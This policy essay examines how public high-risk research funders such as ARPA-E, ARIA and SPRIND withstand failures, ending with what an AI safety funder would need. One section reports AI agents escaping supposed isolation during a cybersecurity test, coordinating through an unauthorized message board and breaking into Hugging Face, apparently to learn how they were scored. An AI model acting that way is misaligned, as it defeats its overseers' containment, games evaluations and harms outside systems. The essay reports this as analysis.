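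Natron closed on 3 September 2025, eliminating 95 jobs in Michigan and California, according to ESS News' *US sodium ion specialist Natron Energy ceases operations* (2025). It had raised more than $363 million since 2012 from investors including United Airlines and an oilfield services company. In April 2025 it announced another $55.4 million, but by June some recent investors had frozen their payments, according to Latitude Media's *Facing liquidity problems, sodium-ion startup Natron Energy closes its doors*.

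Grist blames weaker interest in electric vehicles, but the price of the competing technology is also a likely cause. *Natron Energy to Halt Operations Amid Funding Struggles* reports that lithium carbonate had become more than 70% cheaper, which weakened the case for lithium-free batteries. Solyndra lost its advantage in much the same way when polysilicon prices fell.

### Why neither became a national scandal

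In both cases, private investors who had chosen to take the risk lost most of the money. For every dollar that ARPA-E put into Natron's Michigan plant, the company had raised about $18 elsewhere. North Carolina had not paid out any of the state money it had offered for Natron's planned $1.4 billion factory there.

Neither company's failure was easy for either party to use politically. Envia's troubles became public in late 2013, a year after the presidential election. When Natron closed, Trump's officials were running ARPA-E and using it to promote their own energy policy. They could have blamed the Biden administration for supporting the company, but its investors had kept funding it until after Trump returned to office. Trump's opponents could blame him for the closure, and most of them wanted to defend ARPA-E.

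Luck probably helped too. If GM had tested Envia's cells a year earlier, the story could have come out during the 2012 campaign, when television advertisements already featured Solyndra and could have used Majumdar's slide too. Two cases can't show which of these explanations mattered most. An agency can keep its awards small and its announcements modest, but it can't choose when a company fails.

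### Whether ARPA-E became more cautious

Nobody seems to have measured whether the risk of ARPA-E's projects has changed since 2017. The public evidence shows a clear change of topics and some growth in later-stage awards, but not that early-stage projects have become less risky.

The 2017 review is the best baseline because it covers ARPA-E's first six years, before any president had asked Congress to close the agency. The committee's consultants studied how program directors used their freedom to choose projects, drawing on anonymized data about how projects had performed against their milestones. The committee concluded that this freedom let directors fund relatively risky projects without clearly lowering average short-term performance.

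The committee also found a culture that encouraged risk. Several program directors told the committee that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. They could criticize each other's ideas freely because they trusted one another and did not fear reprisals. Much of this evidence came from people who had worked at the agency and may have remembered it fondly. Program directors also serve short terms, so few of those the committee consulted are likely to be there now, and a culture that depends on them could change within a few years even if the rules stay the same.

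The reviewers warned that political pressure on ARPA-E to show short-term successes "would pose a significant risk of harming its efforts." This was a prediction, so it isn't evidence that the agency later became cautious. They also saw a tension unrelated to Trump. Most awards last about three years, while a new energy technology usually takes decades to reach the market. Even in its early years, ARPA-E had spent some of its money on improving known technologies.

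Researchers could repeat the 2017 analysis on newer projects. They could also compare how strongly outside experts disagreed about the proposals funded each year, since projects that divide experts are often riskier. The number of projects ARPA-E ended early would be less useful by itself, because a rise could mean either that the agency was taking more risks or that it had become less patient with the same risks.

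### New topics are not always safer

In 2018, the administration asked for the second year running to close ARPA-E. The agency's acting head, Chris Fall, opened that year's annual summit by discussing how to answer the critics. According to *ARPA-E Summit Opens Amid Budget Uncertainty*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, he said ARPA-E should try to align its priorities with those of Energy Secretary Rick Perry, such as clean coal and carbon capture, and that its mission had to be clearly different from those of DOE's other research offices.

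Political pressure probably influenced what Fall said about aligning with the secretary, but ARPA-E's director reports to the secretary, and elected governments are entitled to set priorities for energy research. Carbon capture is also hard enough that ARPA-E could still fund many projects that might fail. Fall's other point would, if anything, encourage more risk, since ARPA-E differs from the applied offices mainly in its willingness to try things that probably won't work.

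The second Trump administration has gone further by turning the agency toward firm power, which is available at any hour. The Fusion Report's *ARPA-E Innovations Summit 2026 Highlights* (2026) links the change to Trump's preference for fossil fuels, geothermal energy and nuclear fission over renewables, especially wind.

The turn to firm power does not by itself make the agency's work less risky. One current program, CATALCHEM-E, aims to cut the time needed to develop an industrial catalyst from about ten years to one. ExecutiveGov reports that the catalysts help turn raw materials such as oil and gas into fuels and chemicals. The program suits an administration that favors fossil fuels, but a tenfold improvement is an ambitious target. Conventional solar panels have become so cheap that continuing to improve them might now be the safer choice.

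Some of the change has a non-political reason, which is the 2026 committee's advice to move on from renewables and electric vehicles. According to Grist, the opportunities the review identified include fusion, batteries that store energy across seasons, and carbon-free ways of making steel and cement. The administration favors only some of these. A program director proposing work on cement might therefore find less support than one proposing work on fusion, even if both projects had the same chance of success. In this way, political pressure can distort ARPA-E's choice of projects without making them less risky.

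ARPA-E's fusion funding is the strongest evidence against a general retreat from risk. In April 2026 the agency committed $135 million to technical problems in fusion, such as heating the fuel and making power plants more durable. Its director, Conner Prochaska, said in remarks carried by Nuclear News that the agency funds "what the market can't yet price or predict."

The fusion money does create a different risk. Spread over 18 months, it comes to $90 million a year. That is 29% of ARPA-E's project money for 2026 and would be 56% of the amount requested for 2027, though the agency may also draw on unspent money from earlier years. In the worked example, projects were assumed to fail independently, but projects in one field can fail together, for instance if they all depend on a machine that nobody manages to build. Prochaska has also raised expectations by saying that the question is now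 "how fast we get fusion-generated power on the grid." As with Envia, an ambitious project becomes politically riskier when the agency's director talks as if it will work.

### Fewer and larger awards

SCALEUP looks more like a real shift toward safer projects, because it funds only technologies that have already done well with ARPA-E's money. The agency issued calls for it in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 call has stayed open to new applications. R&D World reports that the latest version, SCALEUP Ready, had $100 million in 2026, and describes energy research money as moving from discovery toward commercialization.

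Hostile budget requests can't fully explain SCALEUP. The program did begin while Trump was asking Congress to close the agency, and it produces results that appropriators can visit. But two of its four calls came in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden was asking for a larger agency. ARPA-E also had little to scale up in its early years. By 2019 it had ten years of projects, some of which had outgrown a laboratory award. ARPA-E describes SCALEUP Ready as a way to keep such technologies from being "stranded" when their first award ends.

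Larger awards may lower ARPA-E's chance of failure but increase its political risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that the agency has $40 million to spend. It could make 16 average awards, each with a 5% chance of success and a 0.2% chance that a failure becomes a scandal. Or it could make two awards of $20 million, each with a 50% chance of success. Suppose that 10% of failures among these larger awards become scandals, because a failed factory attracts more attention than a failed experiment. The chance of having no success falls from 44% to 25%, but the chance of a scandal rises from about 3% to about 10%.

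These larger awards also use up money that could fund early-stage work. Lowry specifies that the $120 million a year the 2026 committee recommended for SCALEUP is meant to be added to the agency's existing budget. If it came out of that budget instead, SCALEUP would take 39% of the project money that Congress provided for 2026, or 75% of what the administration requested for 2027.

A smaller budget could make program directors more cautious even if nobody told them to be. If a program funds 12 teams that each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%. If budget cuts reduce the program to six teams, that chance falls to 26%. A program director who wants something to show after three years then has more reason to choose safer projects. It is unknown whether this has happened at ARPA-E.

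### Who takes the risks now

The 2026 review did find a change in the people who choose the projects. According to Lowry, ARPA-E has been hiring more program directors who are late in their careers or come from national laboratories, and fewer whose experience is only in industry. Many now have leadership experience when they join, but a large majority have never worked at a startup.

This could make the agency more cautious. Someone who has spent 30 years in a large laboratory may be used to steady funding and careful review, and may know established researchers better than newcomers. Years of proposals to close the agency could also have put off younger candidates, who would have had to leave a good job for one that might disappear.

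But the change could have causes other than political pressure. Fusion and nuclear research need expertise that is concentrated in national laboratories. A scientist near retirement can more easily accept a job with a three-year term, and may be bolder than a younger colleague who has to find another job afterward. Lowry says the trend happened "over time," which is too vague to tie it to Trump's budget requests. And no one has shown that program directors from laboratories choose safer projects than directors from startups do.

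The committee recommended that ARPA-E hire people from a wider range of backgrounds and career stages. It also wanted performance measures that "reward risk taking," while keeping investments aligned with gaps in energy technology. This suggests that the committee thought the existing incentives for risk-taking were too weak, but it could have made the same recommendation to an agency whose risk-taking had never changed. Such measures would be hard to design, because rewarding program directors for failed projects would lead to more failures, including careless ones. ARPA-E would do better to judge whether a project was worth trying, given what the program director knew when choosing it.

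Some recent programs suggest that ARPA-E still wants to take chances on people and ideas. *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026* invites early-career scientists and engineers to develop "disruptive" technologies and become independent researchers. Patel reports that FASTER, a quicker funding effort that ARPA-E announced in December 2026, is also meant to find opportunities outside the agency's established programs. These are statements of intent, and the agency could still choose conventional ideas. FASTER is too new to have results.

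Following the committee's advice to publish lessons from projects that missed their milestones would more directly test the agency's willingness to risk criticism. ARPA-E's relative silence about failures may have protected it, since critics could easily quote a public list of them. But the silence also leaves other researchers to repeat the same mistakes and gives Congress a misleading idea of how often high-risk research works. The Navy laboratory completed its report on Envia's fading cell in June 2012, five months before GM signed its contract. Quartz presumes that GM saw the data, which other teams working on similar batteries could also have used.

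## Rules that protect funders expected to fail

ARPA-E has survived because members of Congress have chosen to save it year after year. A legislature can also promise tolerance of failure in advance, in the law that creates a funder. The UK tried this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which it modeled on DARPA. A Conservative government introduced the bill in March 2021 and promised £800 million. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* became law in February 2022.

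### The clause on failure

Under section 3, headed "tolerance to failure," ARIA "may give particular weight" to the possible benefits of research "that carries a high risk of failure." The word "may" means that ARIA is allowed to do this but not required to, so it could legally fund only safe projects.

The clause is most useful against auditors and lawyers. British public bodies normally have to show that they spend money sensibly. Without the clause, an auditor or a rejected applicant could argue that no reasonable official would back a project that will probably fail. ARIA can answer that Parliament allowed it to take that risk. No court seems to have ruled on the limits of that defence.

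The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) add that ARIA will achieve "only a small fraction" of its goals. They count failure to bring a technology to market as well as failure in the laboratory, so they would cover a company like Natron. But the notes are not part of the law, and neither they nor the Act specifies how many failures to expect. The clause also doesn't stop ministers, legislators or journalists from treating a failed project as a scandal.

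### Ten years without abolition

Until February 2032, ten years after the ARIA Act passed, ministers cannot dissolve ARIA without a new Act. After that they can do so by regulations, which is quicker, but they must consult ARIA first and both Houses of Parliament must approve.

This stops a minister from quietly closing the agency after an early embarrassment, but Parliament can still repeal any Act it has passed. A British government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, so a prime minister who wanted to abolish ARIA would have a much easier time than Trump had with ARPA-E.

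Ten years may also be too short. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee warned in 2021 that such research could take 10 to 15 years to produce results, according to *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (Waitzman, 2021), a briefing for the House of Lords. ARPA-E's history also suggests this. If Congress had given ARPA-E the same protection in its founding law of August 2007, the ban would have expired five months after Trump first proposed closing the agency.

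The ban has not had a real test, because no government has tried to close ARIA. Labour supported the bill while trying to amend it, and kept the agency after winning power in 2024.

### What ministers can still do

Ministers don't need to abolish an agency to control it. The Act leaves the secretary of state, the minister in charge, with these powers:

| Power | Main limit in the Act |
|---|---|
| Decide how much money ARIA gets | None |
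| Attach conditions to the money, including repayment | None |
| Refuse consent to staff pay and terms | None |
| Give ARIA binding orders | National security only |
| Block or remove its executives | National security only |
| Remove the chair | Any ground the minister considers appropriate |
| Demand information | Data protection and legal privilege |

The first row shows the largest gap. The Commons committee had said the government would have to guarantee long-term funding, but under the Act ministers "may" make grants to ARIA and don't have to provide a minimum amount. A government could obey the ban on early dissolution and still leave the agency with almost nothing to spend.

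The power over the chair is less obvious but could matter as much, because the chair appoints the executives, including every chief executive after the first. A minister who disliked ARIA's choices could order it to drop a project only on security grounds, but could replace the chair and wait for the chief executive's term to end, which takes five years at most.

### Objections in Parliament

All the main parties welcomed the bill, but Labour and the Scottish National Party moved 25 amendments in committee, none of which passed.

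One dispute was about whether ARIA should have a mission. Both parties wanted it to work mainly on climate change. Chi Onwurah, then Labour's science spokesperson, warned that an agency with no mission could be "prey to vanity projects." The minister, Amanda Solloway, replied that politicians would keep changing the mission, making long programs harder to run. The Commons rejected the climate mission by 364 votes to 263.

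ARPA-E's experience partly supports both arguments. Lamar Alexander thought its opponents disliked it because they associated it with climate policy, and ARIA's open mission avoids tying the agency to one party's cause. But a specific mission also brings allies who want the results, and without one, ARIA has to find new allies for each program.

The other main dispute was about secrecy. The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request information from public bodies, but Parliament exempted ARIA. Labour also objected to ARIA's exemption from the rules on public contracts, and Onwurah said the two exemptions together would create a "side-door to sleaze in science." Solloway defended the contracts exemption by noting that DARPA also works outside standard government contracting rules.

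The government argued that ARIA should be exempt from freedom of information law because it needed to be small and fast. Ed Miliband, speaking for Labour, replied that DARPA was subject to the American equivalent and had received only 47 requests in the previous year. British law already lets most public bodies refuse a request that needs more than 18 hours of searching. Even if ARIA received 47 requests a year and each took the full 18 hours, the searching would take 846 hours, or about half of one person's working time, which is a real but manageable burden for a small agency.

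Labour changed its mind about the exemption once in office. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, reminded the government in July 2025 of how Labour had voted, the science minister, Lord Vallance, said it had "no plans" to end the exemption, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025), the official record of the debate. Vallance had sat on ARIA's board before he became a minister. He said ARIA had spent 300 hours in a few months answering requests under a separate law on environmental information, which does apply to the agency. So the exemption did not prevent many requests, and it probably did little to protect ARIA's most disputed program, which is about cooling the climate.

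The exemption also doesn't cover public bodies that work with ARIA, so they still have to answer information requests about that work. ARIA must publish an annual report, the National Audit Office audits its accounts, and parliamentary committees can question its leaders.

### How ARIA has fared

By September 2025 ARIA had committed about £450 million to research. Its first chief executive, Ilan Gur, gave this figure to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which oversees ARIA and is now chaired by Onwurah (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Gur, who had helped set up ARPA-E, said program directors review every project each quarter. One director had found within six months that two projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA was shutting them down.

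This did not cause a scandal. Allison Gardner, a Labour member, told Gur that she "completely" supported ARIA's attitude to failure. But it was an easy test, because the projects had barely begun and Gur did not name them in his answer. When another member asked directly about the first directors' failures, Gur said that the only failure would be to see a problem and not act. He then described lessons about how ARIA worked, such as that it had talked to regulators too late about its neurotechnology program. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, said more bluntly that "we expect there to be real failure."

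The climate program, which funds research into deliberately cooling the Earth, was a harder test. It met a public backlash long before anyone could know whether the science would work. Gur told the committee that ARIA's legal exemptions were "not a mandate to operate in secret." ARIA had published its plans for comment and set up a committee of outside experts, who could see all project information and advise on which projects to fund. The experts could not stop a project, but they could publicly criticize the program at any time without permission.

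When Gardner asked about the experts' powers, Gur defended giving them no veto. He thought a committee with a veto would approve only what everyone could accept, which would defeat the purpose of the agency. His arrangement keeps the decision with ARIA but makes it hard to hide a serious objection. It works only if the experts are independent enough to speak up, and when they say nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are satisfied.

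ARIA's worst trouble so far came from its chair's new job, not from a failed project. On 2 September 2026 the public learned that Clifford was taking a senior job at the AI company Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. Two days later, Onwurah wrote to the government in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that this was "a clear conflict of interest," since much of ARIA's research involves AI. She did not accuse Clifford of steering any money. He decided to resign on 6 September, but Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported her view that "questions remain."

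The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah in a letter that officials had known about the job since 31 July. They had decided in August that Clifford could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. That arrangement ended four days after it became public. McDonald let Clifford remain until 6 November while a successor was sought, and barred any partnership between ARIA and Anthropic until then. Solyndra had also looked worse because of who stood to gain, and a clause that excuses failed research doesn't protect a funder from that kind of criticism.

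Two days after Clifford's decision, ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, appeared before a Lords committee. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked her why most of the investors and other partners that ARIA uses to turn research into companies were American. Drayson feared that they would take the best inventions out of Britain. Fisher replied that they had to set up operations in Britain and invest all the money there. She also admitted that too much of ARIA's funding went to Oxford, Cambridge and London. So ARIA's critics have mostly asked who benefits from its money, and a successful project could intensify that complaint.

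Fisher, who had worked at DARPA, said the main difference between the two was that "Aria still has to prove its existence."

### Germany loosens the controls

Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, started in 2019 as a company owned by the federal government. Ministries had to approve many of its investments, public-sector pay rules made it hard to hire from industry, and it had to spend its money within the budget year. Its founding director, Rafael Laguna de la Vera, complained openly that these controls were slowing the agency down.

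The SPRIND Freedom Act, which took effect at the end of 2023, relaxed the restrictions on SPRIND. The agency can now award funding in its own right and buy stakes in companies with less ministerial involvement. It can also carry some money over into later years and pay staff more than the usual public-sector rates.

These changes protect against slow approvals like the one that held up ARPA-E's awards for months in 2017. Faster decisions also make it easier to stop a bad project and move the money. But the German parliament still sets SPRIND's budget every year, and the law has no equivalent of ARIA's ten-year ban. SPRIND survived a change of government in 2025, but the new coalition liked the agency, so this is weak evidence of how it would fare under a hostile one.

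SPRIND also makes failure look ordinary by running some programs as contests with several rounds, funding fewer teams in each. Losing a competition is easier to explain than having a grant canceled. This works best when several teams can attempt the same clearly defined task.

### DARPA's customer

DARPA has had few formal guarantees, but it has had a built-in customer in the armed forces. Hart and Kearney (2017), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, call ARPA-E's lack of such a customer its most notable difference from DARPA. The armed forces are part of the same department as DARPA and have far more money to spend. When a DARPA project works, they can pay to develop it and then buy the product. They also have reason to defend the agency in Congress, because they want the next invention. Military leaders who value one DARPA technology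 are unlikely to care much about the projects that failed.

This protects well against technical failure, but not against moral outrage. In 2003 DARPA was planning a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. Two senators denounced it, and the Pentagon canceled it the next day. John Poindexter, the official in charge, soon resigned. Congress also cut off most of the money for another of his programs, which aimed to find terrorists by searching personal records. Neither program had been shown to fail, and the armed forces had little reason to fight for either. DARPA survived with its budget largely intact.

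Having a customer also narrows an agency's research. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding work without a direct link to a military purpose, which pushed the department's research agencies away from basic science.

No one in government needs ARPA-E's results as a whole in the way that the armed forces need DARPA's, but ARPA-E has found customers for some of its projects. By March 2016, 22 startups it had funded had also received support from the Defense Department. The Navy joined ARPA-E in giving five companies $8.5 million in a second round of funding for efficient cooling equipment. Hart and Kearney found that ARPA-E's companies had nearly three times the odds of other clean energy startups of getting money from another government agency, though the better companies may simply have won both kinds of funding.

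The Commons committee wanted ARIA to have a customer too, such as a government department. The government answered that ARIA could build links with several departments. This gives ARIA more freedom to choose its subjects, but no single department would lose much if it closed.

### A trust fund from oil and gas

In November 2017, while Trump was trying to close ARPA-E, Hart and Kearney proposed a different kind of protection: a trust fund for the agency. Congress would put into it a share of the royalties that companies pay the government for extracting oil and gas on federal land or offshore, so that ARPA-E depended less on annual budget decisions. Hart and Kearney's think tank had suggested similar funds in 2011 and 2016.

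This would protect the agency much more if ARPA-E could spend the money automatically, because a budget request to cut the agency would then have no effect unless Congress changed the law. If Congress still had to release the money each year, the fund would add little protection. The Land and Water Conservation Fund, which pays for parks mainly from offshore oil and gas revenue, depended on Congress to release its money for most of its history, and Congress released less than half of what it was owed. In 2020 Congress made the fund's full $900 million a year automatic.

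Automatic funding would still rise and fall with the price of oil. Suppose royalties are $6 billion a year and ARPA-E gets 5%, or $300 million. If the price halves and production stays the same, the agency gets $150 million, a larger percentage cut than Trump requested for 2027. The fund could save money in good years to soften such cuts, but Congress would be tempted to spend a large reserve elsewhere. A trust fund also wouldn't stop officials from delaying awards, as they did in 2017.

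Congress never adopted the idea, and nobody seems to have explained why. One likely obstacle is that the Treasury, the states and the conservation fund already shared the royalties, so Congress would have had to take money from one of them or let the deficit grow. President Obama had met the same problem in 2013, when Congress did not pass his request for $2 billion over ten years from offshore drilling for research on cleaner vehicles. Appropriators rarely like to give up control over spending, and some environmental groups would have disliked making clean energy research depend on drilling. The need also became less urgent when Congress raised ARPA-E's budget in 2018. In 2020 Congress renewed the agency's authorization instead, so ARPA-E still had to fight for its budget every year.

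### Secrecy or an announced failure rate

A funder can also reduce the political damage from failures by controlling what the public hears about them. It can keep quiet and hope that few failures become public, or announce early that most of its projects will fail.

Suppose the public finds out about 2% of a secretive agency's failures, and each discovery costs the agency £100 million of future budget because people think it was hiding something. Each failure then costs it £2 million on average. An open agency might have 40% of its failures noticed but lose only £3 million each time, for an average of £1.2 million. Openness is cheaper on these invented numbers, but if the open agency lost £10 million each time, its average would be £4 million and secrecy would be cheaper. So the choice depends largely on whether warning people to expect failures makes them more forgiving.

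No experiment seems to have tested whether voters or legislators forgive a failed research project more readily after hearing how many failures to expect, so the nearest evidence is indirect. In *Expectation Setting and Retrospective Voting* (2014), the political scientists Malhotra and Margalit ran survey experiments that varied both what a leader predicted and what then happened. When the leader had real influence over the result, a high prediction that didn't come true reduced support. A funder chooses its own projects, so this suggests it should avoid the kind of overpromising ARPA-E did with Envia. But the leaders in the experiments were hypothetical, and a missed prediction differs from a string of failed grants. Miller and Reeves's finding that executives keep more support when they accept blame also favors openness, though it concerns what leaders say after a crisis.

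ARIA's hearings offer a little evidence about legislators. Those who had been told to expect failures said they would accept them, and one, Kit Malthouse, wanted to call them "discoveries." That would be a mistake, because some failures teach nobody anything, and a funder that relabels all of them gives up its best evidence that it can tell which ones are informative. It is also easy for legislators to promise tolerance before a costly failure involves a specific project and constituency.

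Careless officials can use an announced failure rate as an excuse, so the agency also has to show that each project was worth trying. Critics will judge the agency by that rate, and a small agency can miss it through bad luck. Gur thought ARIA would need between 12 and 20 broad research areas in its first decade, and Clifford said that any one program's success should be enough to justify the whole agency. If each area has an independent 10% chance of such a success, the chance that none succeeds is 28% with 12 areas and 12% with 20. ARIA could judge every area's chances correctly and still have no major success when the ban on dissolving it ends in 2032.

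## What a public AI safety funder would need to survive visible failures

ARIA is also one of the few public bodies that fund AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this research concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what people intend even as it becomes more capable. Governments spend little on this research, and some of the public bodies involved have no law of their own to protect them.

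| Body | Money for AI safety | Legal footing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK), Alignment Project | More than £27 million in one round | Part of a government department | No similar round likely in 2026 |
| ARIA (UK), Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Its own Act | Now focused on software tools and cybersecurity |
| CAISSI (US), formerly CAISI | $10 million a year, mainly for testing | No founding law | No permanent director |
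| National Science Foundation (US) | No single budget line | Its own law | President seeks cuts to science agencies |
| DARPA (US) | No single budget line | Part of the Defense Department | Funds work with military uses |

### Britain's two funders

A Conservative government set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the government abolished the science department that AISI belonged to. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, objected that the department "made sense." AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, according to the British Society for Immunology. The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* lists several functions that left the Cabinet Office at the same time to slim it down, so ministers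 probably moved AISI there because they considered it important. ARIA now answers to a new department for business and science.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly studies and tests AI models itself, but it also leads a fund for outside researchers. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. The money comes from a coalition that includes public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and AISI announced new partners and another £12 million along with the first 60 grants. AISI does not expect to run a similar round in 2026, though it plans other grants for academics. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised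 AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but did not say how much would go to outside researchers.

ARIA has put more into a single program and has already dropped much of the program's original plan, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Researchers were to build mathematical tools for proving that a system could not break stated safety rules. ARIA also wanted to develop specialized AI systems that could use these tools, and to test the results on practical problems such as supply chains. It gave up on the specialized systems in late 2025 because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that ARIA thought it could do more good by building better tools for everyone's models.

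ARIA later canceled the second round of practical trials too. It had planned the trials to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan depended on a hypothesis that companies might not openly release AI with dangerous uses, and ARIA wrote that rapid progress had ended up "falsifying" it. The first-round trials could run to their scheduled end, and the program turned to cybersecurity under a new director, Nora Ammann.

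ARIA admitted that it had made a wrong bet, and no scandal followed. When Onwurah wrote to the AI minister for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2026, she asked about ARIA only in connection with Clifford's new job. But this was a mild test of political tolerance, because the bet was about what companies would do and nobody could point to a funded team whose work had failed.

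### America's testing center

The Biden administration founded AISI's American counterpart as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's. In April the center's new director lost the job within days, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

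CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly tests AI systems. NIST had $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

Trump has asked for more money for the center, whereas he has repeatedly asked for less for ARPA-E. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows that the 2027 request would raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 28%, not counting projects that members of Congress had added. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a House hearing in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

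So the center is in less danger of closing than of changing its purpose. The extra money is for testing AI for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, but also for promoting American AI abroad and securing the country's "dominance over foreign competitors." That second aim may make it awkward for the center to publish findings of a serious flaw in an American model.

In 2023, the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, announced a $20 million program on the safety of machine-learning systems, partly with a philanthropic funder's money. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress largely protected science funding for 2026 and that Trump then proposed cuts again.

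DARPA pays for safety work that the armed forces can use. ARIA (2025) credits a DARPA program with showing a decade ago that mathematical proofs could make software meaningfully secure. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led that program.

### Five ways to fail

AI safety research can go wrong in several ways that would look very different to a legislator. Nobody has measured the political damage from each, so this ranking is an inference from what hurt DOE, ARPA-E and ARIA.

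| Likely damage | Failure | What a critic could say |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | A funded tool misses a danger before an accident | The government's own test passed it |
| High | The money mainly helps a large company | Taxpayers paid for a rich company's research |
| Uncertain | The research makes AI more capable | The government sped up the danger |
| Low, unless oversold | A method works only on small models | The funder announced a false success |
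| Lowest | A null result | The money bought nothing |

A missed danger would do the funder the most political harm because there would be victims, a date and an investigation. Even an excellent tool will probably miss something eventually. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous AI models, and ten dangerous models are developed over several years. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. On average it would catch nine models that might otherwise have reached the public, but the press would cover a missed one far more.

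The next risk is helping a large company, which can embarrass a funder even when the research succeeds. George Kaiser's stake made Solyndra look worse, and Clifford lost his post at ARIA although nobody had accused him of steering money. This problem is hard to avoid in safety research because a method that makes AI models more reliable also makes them easier to sell, so a company can profit from the result the public wanted. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan, Ammann offers the useful rule that an ARIA program should aim for something unlikely to happen without ARIA. But an outsider can't easily check what Anthropic or OpenAI would have paid for on its own.

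Research that makes AI more capable could do more harm than a subsidy to a rich company, but it is harder to turn into a scandal. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to get AI systems to do what people wanted, and it later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. People still disagree about whether that made the world safer, and few voters have heard of the dispute. But if criminals shut down a hospital using an attack method that could be traced to a publicly funded study, this kind of failure would probably move to the top of the list.

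Methods that work only on small models will probably be a common kind of failure. Academics often can't afford to experiment on the largest systems, which is one reason the Alignment Project offers grants of computing power as well as money. Suppose a lie detector catches 95% of a small model's false statements but only 60% of a leading model's. The early paper honestly reported a result that was worth following up. The funder gets into trouble only if it has already told a minister that it can detect lying AI, much as ARPA-E celebrated Envia's battery before GM had tested it.

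A null result, where a team tests an idea and finds no effect, is the easiest failure to defend. It harms no one, and a £450,000 grant is usually too small to make national headlines. Many null results in a row would still be a problem, because a legislator could reasonably ask whether the funder knew how to choose projects.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test calculated their scores.

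OpenAI has taken most of the blame. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November. But politicians also began asking about the government's part. In a letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked what the incident meant for "the UK's AI safety framework" and whether companies were testing their systems well enough before release. She then turned to ARIA. The two subjects were separate, but if a public funder had been connected in any way to the failed test, its role would have been an obvious next question.

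If a public grant had paid for the software meant to keep the agents apart, a legislative committee could demand the reviewers' scores and the program director's emails, as the House committee did with DOE's after Solyndra collapsed. It would look for a reviewer who had warned that the software might fail. The funder could answer that the work was experimental and that experiments often fail. That answer would be much weaker than it is for a failed battery, because somebody had relied on the software to contain a real danger. It would help if the funder had published the software's known limits beforehand and OpenAI had exceeded them.

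The incident also seems to have brought in money. Security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models had put governments under pressure to act before Britain announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An AI accident makes safety research look more necessary, provided the public doesn't blame the researchers, whereas a solar company's bankruptcy makes solar subsidies look worse. A safety funder could therefore gain support after other people's failures but still lose it if one of its own projects fails.

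### Less to show than an energy funder

ARPA-E's supporters can defend it by citing patents, companies and money from investors, but a safety funder's best result may be an accident that did not happen. Suppose its research halves the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 4% to 2%. The chance of ten years without one then rises from 66% to 82%. Ten accident-free years would be only about 1.2 times as likely with the research as without it, so they would be weak evidence that the money helped. A funder would have to show intermediate results instead, such as dangerous flaws that companies fixed after a funded team reported them.

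AI safety grants also reach fewer places than ARPA-E's. ARPA-E has funded about four projects for every district in the House of Representatives. The Alignment Project's first 60 grants were spread across several countries, and even if each had gone to a different British constituency, they would have reached fewer than a tenth of the 650. Few legislators will have a local project to protect, so a safety funder will need support from those who care about AI safety itself.

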